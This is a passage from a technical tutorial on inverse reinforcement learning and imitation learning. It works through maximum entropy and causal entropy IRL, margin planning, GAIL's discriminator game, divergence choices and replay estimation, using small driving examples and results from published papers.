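The expert's policy would fall short of the estimates by at most Δ, so the learner's best policy does too. Replacing the estimates with the expert's true values adds at most another Δ. Errors don't compound in this argument, so it avoids the exponential growth in error that can occur when cloning with continuous actions. The guarantee requires that the learner know how its actions affect the environment and that the true reward belong to the class.

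The reward is still ambiguous, but this now affects only the critic. Zahavy and colleagues identify the learner's side of the game with apprenticeship learning and the critic's side with IRL, which has no unique solution. Suppose the expert in the worked game always plays A. The learner's only safe choice is then A as well, but the critic can keep the learner's payoff at zero with any weight from 7/9 to 1 on the first feature. These are exactly the permitted weights under which A is optimal. If the designer adds negated features, the critic can also choose the zero reward without doing any worse once the learner has matched the expert.

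When the learner beats the expert, the expert could not have been maximising the critic's reward. Under the weights (3/11, 8/11) in the original game, the expert does worse than both B and C. The critic chose those weights to minimise the learner's lead, so they aren't evidence of what the expert wanted. The weights from the last round are even less informative, because they keep shifting as the learner changes policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for the critic applies to the average of its rewards over all the rounds.

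An imitator only needs to know how policies compare, and potential shaping doesn't change the comparison. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) therefore trains the critic's reward before the game starts, aiming for a shaped version of the true reward, which can be learned from the demonstrations.

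## Which of the many matching policies should be chosen?

With feature matching, we don't need to choose among rewards, but we still have to choose among policies. In the two-state world, for example, very different drivers share the feature expectations (6.90, 3.10), and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no rule for choosing among them.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature expectations, the learner takes the one with the highest entropy,

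H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ),

where τ is a path and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. A matching distribution with lower entropy favours some paths over others in ways that the expert's feature expectations don't justify.

### From the constraint to a formula

Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome, and write φ(τ) for the feature totals along a path. The learner has to maximise H(p) subject to two constraints: Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E, and Σ p(τ) = 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here a vector w with one entry per feature and a number λ:

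−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ)φ(τ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0, so

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ)).

The multipliers w therefore act as reward weights, although the original problem did not include a reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely.

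To find w, the learner can maximise the average log probability of the demonstrations, which is w·μ_E − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of φ(τ) under p, so the gradient is

μ_E − Σ p(τ)φ(τ),

the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. The function has no false peaks, and at its maximum the gradient is zero, so the two sets of totals are equal. Maximum likelihood under this formula and entropy maximisation under the matching constraint therefore give the same answer.

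### Three routes to work

Suppose a driver can choose among three routes, which save −1, 0 and 1 minutes compared with the usual journey, and the driver saves 0.5 minutes on average. Taking the routes with probabilities (0, 0.5, 0.5) matches this average, and so does (0.25, 0, 0.75). The first policy never uses the slow route and the second never uses the middle one, but the average gives no reason to exclude either route.

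Under the maximum-entropy formula, the probabilities are proportional to e^(−w), 1 and e^w. The feature's expected value is 0.5 when w is 0.834, which gives probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The entropy is 0.901, compared with 0.693 and 0.562 for the other two distributions.

Gradient ascent finds this weight quickly. At w = 0 the three routes are equally likely and the average is 0, so the gradient is 0.5. Adding it to w raises the average to 0.32, and adding the new gradient of 0.18 raises it to 0.42. With further steps, w approaches 0.834.

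*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification, based on prediction. Suppose the learner gives each route τ a probability p(τ) and incurs a loss of −log p(τ) when the driver takes that route. If it predicts the maximum-entropy probabilities, its expected loss is log Z(w) − 0.5w, or 0.901, for any true probabilities that give an average feature value of 0.5. No other prediction can guarantee a lower expected loss, because the driver's true probabilities might be the maximum-entropy ones, and then 0.901 is the lowest possible. A learner that predicted (0, 0.5, 0.5) would have an infinite loss if the driver ever took the slow route.

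### Margins and inconsistent experts

Two years earlier, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, had proposed choosing weights that make each demonstrated path τᵢ beat every alternative τ by a margin:

w·φ(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·φ(τ) + L(τ, τᵢ).

The loss L measures how much an alternative path differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the teacher avoided. The demonstration must therefore beat very different paths by a larger margin. The slack ζᵢ allows the demonstration to fall short of this margin, and a quadratic programme minimises the total penalty for these shortfalls plus a penalty on the size of w. The learner then plans the best path for the resulting weights.

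This method suits teachers who know what they want. After Ratliff and colleagues demonstrated a single path along a road on a satellite image, their planner followed roads in a different region, and after they demonstrated a single path through trees, it kept to the trees. They also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly, which was right 70–85% of the time but produced paths that matched the teacher's poorly.

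They aimed to reproduce the teacher's choices on new maps and did not claim that the teacher was optimising a reward. But their method looks for a reward that makes those choices optimal, which causes trouble when the teacher is inconsistent.

Suppose the driver takes the middle route on half of the trips and the fast route on the other half, and let L be 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one. Raising w from 0 to 1 reduces the slack on the fast trips by as much as it increases the slack on the others. If the penalty on slack is proportional to its size, these changes cancel, and the penalty on w makes the programme return zero. If the driver instead takes the fast route on 60% of trips, the weight becomes positive and the planner takes the fast route every time. The weights don't reproduce the driver's mixture of routes in either case.

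Ziebart and colleagues made this criticism in general terms, arguing that margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Gammelli and colleagues likewise recommend margin methods for cases where one reward is clearly better than the others.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

To test their method, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route with 22 features based on its turns and its miles on each type of road. They trained on about a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination.

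A map this large has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, calculating for each road segment the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue. The probability of each turn is its share of this sum. A forward pass then adds up the expected visits to each segment, which give the learner's feature totals for the gradient. For speed, the researchers limited training to a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

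| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy beat margin planning by 3.5 percentage points of route distance, but beat the action-based model by only one. The action-based model also assigns probabilities, but separately at each junction, with an action's probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the value of taking the action and then following the best route.

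### Should the number of routes matter?

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road at first and then split. The two roads out of A are equally good, so the action-based model gives each 50%. The separate route therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

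The action-based model therefore gives extra probability to routes with fewer branches, and can even make the worst route the most likely. If the two routes that share a road each earn 0.3 units more reward than the separate route, the action-based model gives them 29% each and the separate route 43%. Maximum entropy gives them about 36% each and the separate route 27%.

Counting routes can also mislead. Suppose the two branching routes differ only in which side of a small park they pass. A driver might regard them as one route, but maximum entropy still sends two-thirds of the traffic along them. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain that routes with shared roads have correlated appeal, and that transport researchers have developed several corrections for this correlation. Maximum entropy avoids preferences among the listed alternatives, but someone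 still has to decide what counts as an alternative. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions a version that maximises entropy over policies instead of paths.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared the same three approaches in a much larger test on recorded trips, and found no advantage for the maximum-entropy model over the action-based one. With linear rewards, both predicted 45.2% of car routes exactly, while margin planning predicted 42.4%. A richer reward model raised all three to between 48.5% and 49.2%, so in this test the reward model mattered more than the rule for choosing among matching behaviours.

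The paper also orders the three methods by how much of the route they choose at random. Margin planning follows the best route from the start, the action-based model makes one random choice and then follows the best route, and maximum entropy keeps choosing at random until the destination. Most of the gain over margin planning came with the first random choice.

### When actions have random outcomes

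The taxi model treats every turn as certain to succeed. For worlds with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and proposed an approximation that multiplies exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of each transition along the path. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument heuristic and derive the formula rigorously. They show that, among the distributions that match the features, it gives the one closest to what the environment's dynamics alone would produce.

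The formula's rigorous derivation doesn't make it a good model of an agent. It treats both actions and their outcomes as choices, but an agent chooses only its actions. Osa and colleagues consider this one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks.

An example adapted from Gleave and Toyer shows the effect. A driver can take the main road, with a reward of 0, or a shortcut through a river. The shortcut is equally likely to save time, with a reward of 1, or sink the car, with a reward of −100, so its expected reward is −49.5. But the path formula gives the main road a weight of e⁰ = 1, a successful shortcut 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, and a failed shortcut almost 0. It therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 58% of the time and almost never sinks.

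If a careful driver takes the main road 99% of the time, this model can fit that behaviour only if the time saved has a reward of −3.9 or less, which falsely implies that the driver dislikes arriving early.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices. The causal entropy of a policy, in Gleave and Toyer's discounted version, is

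H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Each term depends on the current state, which the agent knows, and not on later states. The ordinary entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results.

The policy with the highest causal entropy, subject to matching, satisfies

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

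π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These equations are the usual ones for an optimal policy, except that V is a "soft" maximum of the action values instead of their ordinary maximum. The average over the next state s′ is now outside the logarithm, so the shortcut has a value of −49.5 and the model almost never takes it.

When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the equations reduce to the exponential formula for paths. In the three-route example, the soft value of the shared road is log 2 higher than that of the separate road because two routes continue from it. The driver is therefore twice as likely to take the shared road, and each route again has probability one third. The action-based model gave the separate route a higher probability because it scored each road by its best continuation alone.

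Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal and non-causal models on simulated chases in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves could fail at random. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better across six set-ups. The agents switched at random between optimal policies for different horizons, so neither model had generated the data.

### A game with a reward for randomness

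Attaching multipliers to the matching constraint turns the problem into a game:

min over w of max over π of [ H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E) ].

The critic chooses the weights w, and the learner chooses a policy with high reward and high causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer solve this game by repeatedly computing the learner's best policy from the soft equations, then moving w a small step in the direction μ_E − μ(π). This step raises the weight on any feature whose expected value is lower for the learner than for the expert.

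In Syed and Schapire's game, the weights were non-negative and added up to 1, so the learner could beat the expert. Here the weights can be any numbers, so if the learner differs from the expert on any feature, in either direction, the critic can lower the payoff without limit. The learner must therefore match the expert exactly on every feature, and it chooses the policy with the highest entropy among those that do.

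In the two-state world, if the reward depends only on the state, the learner heads for the Road with the same probability p from either state, so it makes 1 + 9p discounted visits there. Matching 6.90 visits requires p = 65.5%.

| Policy with feature expectations (6.90, 3.10) | Swerves on the Road | Climbs from the Ditch | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely swerves, never climbs | 5% | 0% | 1.37 |
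| Often swerves, always climbs | 50% | 100% | 4.78 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 34.5% | 65.5% | 6.44 |

No other matching policy has as much entropy as the one in the last row. It has the same value as the other two under every reward that is linear in the two features. But it swerves nearly seven times as often as the first driver, so it would be a poor prediction of what that driver does next.

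A perfect expert causes a different problem. The maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so it can exactly match a driver who never swerves only if the Road's weight exceeds the Ditch's by an infinite amount. Allowing a small mismatch solves this. If the learner accepts 9.9 visits to the Road instead of 10, the weights differ by only about 5.

### Acting on the weights

The maximum-entropy policy makes mistakes at random because the expert's feature expectations reflect its mistakes. A learner can instead keep the weights and plan optimally for them. In the two-state world, the Road's weight exceeds the Ditch's by 0.71 for all three policies in the table, so the best plan is to drive steadily. This plan earns 10 under the true reward, instead of 6.90.

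Ziebart and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Margin planning learned a poor controller because no cost function made such flights optimal. The best controller for the causal-entropy weights did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. They say the cost's quadratic form guarantees this result.

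The test suited the method because the demonstrator had the kind of goal the method assumes and its errors were noise. In general, planning optimally loses the matching guarantee. If the driver's true reward were (−1, 0) and the driver kept returning to the Road by mistake, steady driving would lower the value from −6.90 to −10.

Maximizing entropy selects a single policy, but this doesn't show that the weights are the expert's motives. The method returns one set of weights, and its distribution is over paths, not over reward functions as the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues says. The weights aren't always unique, because adding the same number to both weights in the two-state world doesn't change the policy, and Gleave and Toyer prove that potential shaping doesn't change the soft policy either.

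The weights have a meaningful scale, unlike an optimal expert's reward, because doubling them makes the policy less random. But the scale combines how much the expert cares with how carefully it chooses. On the three routes to work, a weight of 0.834 fits a driver who cares little about time but chooses the route carefully equally as well as one who cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

The weights also depend on the demonstrations only through the feature expectations, so the model can't distinguish the first two drivers in the table. If climbing out of the Ditch became impossible and neither driver changed its habits on the Road, the first would still make 6.90 discounted visits to the Road, but the second only 1.82. The model would predict the same behaviour for both. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that, in real traffic, a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict how drivers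 respond to a toll or a closed road.

More detailed features would distinguish the two drivers. With one feature for every state-action pair, matching alone determines the policy in each state the expert visits, so entropy doesn't affect the choice there.

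## Can the whole distribution of behaviour be matched instead?

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the learner has to match the expert's whole occupancy measure, and nobody has to guess which features matter. This becomes difficult when there are many pairs to match. The two-state world has four, but a robot with continuous sensors has infinitely many.

The learner can only choose among tables that some policy can produce. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s|s′, a′) the probability of moving there after action a′ in state s′. A table ρ of non-negative numbers must satisfy the flow constraints, one for each state s:

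Σₐ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).

As Syed and colleagues proved, dividing each entry by its state's total then recovers the policy π(a|s). This works because the table and that policy's true occupancy measure satisfy the same equations,

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × (p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)).

One step through the environment can't enlarge the total difference between the two, and discounting multiplies it by γ. The total difference is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero.

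The constraints are linear, so any average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues use this to find a policy with a single linear programme. It chooses ρ and a number B to

maximise B, subject to the flow constraints and B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) ρ(s, a) − μ_E(i) for every feature i.

B is the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature, so the programme solves the same game as MWAL, but in one calculation. On a 24-by-24 grid with 576 features, it took about 2 seconds, while MWAL took 130.

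The linear programme did less well with imperfect experts. In the driving tests with randomly chosen rewards, its policies scored 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12, while MWAL's scored 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme chooses poorly among them. It also requires known transition probabilities and a problem small enough to write out as a table.

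### Turning a penalty on rewards into a distance

Ho and Ermon found a way to match occupancy measures without such a table. They began by asking which policy a learner ends up with if it infers a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimises that reward. They allow any function r(s, a) as the reward, but add a convex penalty ψ(r) that makes some rewards less attractive than others. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the IRL step picks r to minimise

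ψ(r) + max over π of [ H(π) + Σ r(s, a) ρ_π(s, a) ] − Σ r(s, a) ρ_E(s, a).

It therefore looks for a reward under which even the best policy scores only slightly higher than the expert, where the policy's score includes its causal entropy H. The reinforcement learning step then returns the best policy for that reward.

Because policies correspond to occupancy measures, the IRL step solves

min over r of max over ρ of [ H(ρ) + Σ r(s, a)(ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) + ψ(r) ].

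The expression in brackets is concave in ρ and convex in r, and the flow constraints define a bounded convex set. The minimax theorem therefore allows the order to be swapped, so that ρ comes first. The terms that contain r then reduce to a quantity that depends only on the two occupancy measures:

d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over r of [ Σ r(s, a)(ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)) − ψ(r) ].

The remaining problem is to minimise d(ρ, ρ_E) − H(ρ). Causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so only one ρ is optimal for the inferred reward, and that ρ also minimises d − H. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore gives the same policy as minimising d − H directly, so the learner can skip the separate IRL step.

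The penalty ψ determines the distance d. For example, if ψ(r) is half the sum of the squared rewards, the best r for each pair is ρ_E − ρ, and d is half the sum of the squares of these differences.

### No penalty, a restricted class, and a classifier

Without a penalty, d is infinite unless ρ equals ρ_E, because any difference can be multiplied by an arbitrarily large reward, so the learner must match the expert exactly. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints, one for each state-action pair. An expert that never swerves would need infinite reward differences, so the IRL step has no finite solution, although the matching problem does.

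Exact matching is also a bad idea with limited recordings. Most state-action pairs in a large environment don't appear in the data, so their estimated frequency is zero and the learner must avoid them all, even those the expert would sometimes visit.

Feature matching corresponds to a penalty of zero for rewards w·φ(s, a) whose weight vector w has length at most 1, and an infinite penalty for all other rewards. The distance is then the length of μ_E − μ(π), as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 instead gives Syed and Schapire's game. These distances are easy to calculate, but they don't measure differences in behaviour that leave the feature expectations unchanged.

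Ho and Ermon wanted a distance that registers every difference and still works with samples. Their penalty allows any positive reward and equals r − log(1 − e^(−r)), averaged over the expert's state-action pairs. Scale both occupancy measures so that they add up to 1, and write D for e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. The terms ρ_E r cancel, leaving

d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over D of Σ [ ρ(s, a) log D(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

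This is the score of a classifier that sees a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner and not the expert. The best classifier is D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). Substituting it gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL(ρ‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), where m is the average of ρ and ρ_E.

Here KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when p and q are equal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore also zero only when the two distributions it compares are equal.

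### Training the policy and the classifier together

Ho and Ermon called the resulting algorithm generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier, or discriminator, is the critic in this game. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
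2. Adjust the discriminator slightly to make it better at separating these pairs from the expert's.
3. Use −log D as the reward, and improve the policy by a small step that keeps its action probabilities close to their previous values.

Suppose the expert in the two-state world always drives steadily, and the learner swerves one time in twenty and then stays in the Ditch. The best discriminator assigns D = 0.40 to steady driving, which gives a reward of 0.93. It assigns D = 1 to swerving and staying, which only the learner does, and this gives a reward of 0. If the learner tries climbing, it also earns 0 for that step, but it returns to the Road, where it can earn 0.93 per step. The learner can therefore discover through reinforcement learning that climbing is worthwhile, although the demonstrations never show a climb.

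In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained on the true reward. Each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. These are some of the average scores:

| Task and number of demonstrations | Random policy | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
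| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

On the humanoid, extra demonstrations helped cloning but hardly changed the feature-matching result, as one would expect if the features left out something important. GAIL reached the expert's level even with the smallest dataset.

Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, was an exception. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43. Feature matching also did slightly better than GAIL on most dataset sizes in Mountain Car, a simple task, although Ho and Ermon write that GAIL was always better on the classic control tasks.

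GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed by using far more interaction with the environment. For the humanoid, 80 demonstrations contained about 4,000 state-action pairs, while training used 75 million pairs, collected in 1,500 rounds of 50,000. Ho and Ermon say that this is comparable to the amount needed to train the expert from the true reward. Collecting that much data is practical in a simulator but not on most physical robots. They suggested reducing the amount by starting from a policy trained with behavioural cloning.

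### Why the final critic is uninformative

At a perfect match, the best discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to every pair that the expert visits, so the reward −log D is log 2, or about 0.69, for each of them. The reward takes this value because, when ρ equals ρ_E, the difference between them drops out of the critic's objective and only the penalty remains, which is smallest at r = log 2.

If the expert visits every state-action pair, this reward is the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal under it. If the expert visits only some pairs, the data don't constrain the discriminator on the others. A new learner couldn't recover the task from the final discriminator in either case. Osa and colleagues therefore say that GAIL can't be fully classified as IRL.

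Other distances have the same problem. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a family of methods that differ in how they convert the ratio ρ_E/ρ into a reward. One uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero everywhere when the two distributions match perfectly. Successful training therefore ends with the zero reward that IRL was supposed to avoid.

With a positive weight on causal entropy, the learner stops slightly short of a perfect match, and the remaining differences in reward are just large enough to offset the preference for randomness. In their main tests, Ho and Ermon used an entropy term only for some of the Reacher runs.

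### What the distances penalise

Behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood also minimises a divergence, KL(π_E‖π), between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. This is a forward KL because the expert comes first. The same divergence between occupancy measures, KL(ρ_E‖ρ), also depends on the states that the learner reaches.

The steady expert and two learners that each swerve one time in twenty show the difference:

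| Measure | Stays in the Ditch | Climbs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL between occupancy measures | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Reverse KL between occupancy measures | infinite | infinite |
| Largest gap under any reward between 0 and 1 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Actual imitation gap | 3.10 | 0.43 |

Reverse KL, KL(ρ‖ρ_E), where ρ is the learner's distribution and ρ_E is the expert's, is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in expected value between two distributions over a chosen class of test functions. When the test functions are rewards, it is the largest gap in expected reward between the learner and the expert. Feature matching uses an integral probability metric with a narrow class of test functions.

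*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke et al., 2019) shows that behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions over whole trajectories. It also proves that the divergence between trajectory distributions is never smaller than the divergence between average state-action distributions, or occupancy measures. A perfect clone would therefore match the expert's occupancy measure too. The choice of divergence matters when the learner can't match the expert perfectly.

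Such failures are common. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that policies for continuous actions often draw each action from a bell curve, which can't reproduce every expert. Suppose the expert who passes a tree one metre to the left or right equally often now varies a little, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres on each side. The learner can choose only the centre of a single bell curve with the same spread:

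| Measure | Aims at the tree | Always passes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| Reverse KL | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Difference in average position | 0 m | 1 m |

Forward KL heavily penalises leaving out something the expert does, so it favours the path into the tree, which is not too far from either of the expert's routes. Reverse KL heavily penalises doing something the expert rarely does, so it favours passing safely on one side. An integral probability metric penalises only differences that its test functions measure, so the crash gets a perfect score if they measure only average position.

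Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for such tasks. They say that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, like forward KL, covers all of the expert's alternatives, and they report that GAIL also averages between routes in practice. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, instead say that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is more likely than forward KL to pick one alternative. Neither description is true in general, because minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence picks a side in the tree example but can favour the middle when the routes are closer together or the bell curve is wider.

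Ghasemipour and colleagues also investigated whether adversarial methods beat cloning because they match the expert's states or because they don't use forward KL, as cloning does. They compared cloning with AIRL, a variant of GAIL that minimises reverse KL and aims to learn a reusable reward, and with their own FAIRL, which was meant to minimise forward KL between occupancy measures. With four demonstrations on the simulated Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Since FAIRL did well despite using forward KL, they concluded that state matching explains the advantage over cloning.

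The reasoning has a gap, because maximising FAIRL's reward doesn't reliably reduce the forward KL. The reward, −u log u with u = ρ_E/ρ, averages to minus the forward KL under the current policy, but policy improvement treats it as fixed even though ρ changes with the policy. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between two state-action pairs and the learner divides its time 60:40. The first pair, which the learner already overuses, has a reward of 0.15 and the second has −0.28, so policy improvement would shift more time to the first pair and increase the mismatch.

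The DAgger result in the same tests is better evidence that states matter most. DAgger uses the same supervised loss as cloning, and so the same direction of KL, but trains on states the learner reaches. With 32 demonstrations' worth of expert data, it scored 6,978 on the Ant, while cloning scored 147. The cloning baseline may have been unusually weak, though, since its score on another task, Walker, fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32.

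### Replacing the discriminator

GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, so each change to the policy alters the data the discriminator has to classify. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) notes that GANs are unstable to train even when they generate single images instead of sequences of actions. GANs can also collapse onto a few kinds of output.

The paper replaces the discriminator with diffusion models, which learn a distribution by ordinary regression. Training adds noise to examples, and a network learns the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy example rises fastest. If the scores for the learner's states match those for the expert's, the two distributions are the same. Each regression has a fixed target, but the learner's distribution still changes as its policy improves.

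The more recent *FM-IRL* (2025) constructs the reward using flow matching, a related way of training generative models. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly minimises a divergence between state distributions without learning a reward, and it limits the size of each policy update to keep training stable. Its actions are the sampling steps of a diffusion model, so it isn't evidence about controlling robots. Jain and colleagues' successor-feature method, which also avoids a discriminator, does have results on simulated movement tasks.

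Matching only the states gives a weaker guarantee. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without recorded actions, warns that equal state distributions don't generally ensure similar behaviour. For example, the driver who rarely swerves but never climbs spends as much time on the Road as the one who swerves half the time but always climbs. Matching pairs of successive states would distinguish them, but it assumes that the learner can make the same transitions as the expert.

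### Matching noise in the demonstrations

Even with perfect optimisation, the learner matches the recorded behaviour rather than the expert's true distribution. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make the learner worse than one trained by behavioural cloning.

To adapt their example, suppose each trip starts with a choice between two buttons. The expert always presses the green one, which sends the car into the fast or the slow lane with equal probability for the remaining 99 steps. The red button always leads to the slow lane. In six of ten recorded trips, the car happens to go into the slow lane.

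A clone presses the green button, as the expert does, and drives just as well. A learner that matches the recorded distribution can press red on 20% of its trips, which raises its share of slow trips to 60%. Pressing red this often creates a mismatch with the recorded distribution at one step but removes the mismatch at the other 99. If each step in the fast lane gives a reward of 1, the learner's expected total is 39.6, compared with 49.5 for the expert.

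Swamy and colleagues show that empirical matching loses at most on the order of T√(|S|/N), where |S| is the number of states, T the number of steps and N the number of demonstrations. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 3.2 out of 100 for 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, compared with 10 for cloning. Cloning's bound falls faster with more data, and in this example it is lower beyond a million demonstrations.

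Replay estimation combines the methods to get a better estimate of the expert's distribution:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two parts and train a clone on the first.
2. Run the clone many times in a simulator.
3. Use the simulated trajectories for the stretches where the clone has been reliable at every step so far, and the second part of the demonstrations for everything else.
4. Match the combined estimate with GAIL or another matching method.

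In the example, the clone presses green thousands of times, and the estimated share of slow trips approaches 50%. The learner then has no reason to press red.

This method generalises Mimic-MD to problems without a table of states. In the tabular case, it achieves the same bound as Mimic-MD, up to logarithmic factors. That bound is about 1 in the calculation above. For larger problems, Swamy and colleagues train several clones and treat them as reliable where they agree.

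Swamy and colleagues compared replay estimation with an improved version of GAIL on simulated walking and hopping tasks, using at most 20 demonstrations. The improved GAIL used an integral probability metric, a smoother discriminator and better optimisers. With 12 demonstrations on a walking task, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while the improved GAIL made little progress. After publication, they tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own method. This narrowed the difference in the tests with added noise, but replay estimation still performed much better there. Its advantage depends on an accurate simulator, because errors in the simulated transitions would carry over into the distribution the learner tries to match.

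## Should a learner match rewards or action values?

GAIL and feature matching compare the total rewards of the expert and the learner, so the learner has to run its policy in the environment. Behavioural cloning compares actions in recorded states and never runs the policy. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al.) treats both approaches as games against a critic. The games differ in whether the critic chooses reward or action-value functions, and in whose states it uses to compare the expert and the learner.

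### Three ways to write the imitation gap

Let an episode last T steps, without discounting. The imitation gap compares the expert's trajectories with the learner's. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, expresses the same gap using trajectories from only one of them.

Let Q_E(s, a) be the expert's action value, and V_E(s) its average over the actions the expert would take in state s. The lemma states that

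gap = E_learner[ Σₜ (V_E(sₜ) − Q_E(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

Ross and colleagues proved their uTε bound by having the learner hand control to the expert at different steps, and the same method proves the lemma. Moving the handover one step later lowers the return by V_E(sₜ) − Q_E(sₜ, aₜ) on average, and these losses add up to the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. The uTε bound replaces each loss with its largest possible value.

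If the expert drives first and hands over to the learner, the same argument gives

gap = E_expert[ Σₜ (Q_π(sₜ, aₜ) − V_π(sₜ)) ],

where Q_π and V_π are the learner's values.

In the discounted two-state world, one learner swerves one time in twenty and then stays in the Ditch. From the Road, driving steadily for one step and then following this learner's policy is worth 7.21, while following its policy from the start is worth 6.90 on average. The expert makes 10 discounted visits to the Road, so the gap is 10 × 0.31 = 3.10, which matches the earlier calculation on the learner's states. For the learner that climbs out of the Ditch, the two values differ by only 0.043, so the gap is 0.43.

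The two gaps differ because the learners' action values depend on what they do in the Ditch, which the recordings don't show.

### Three games and their bounds

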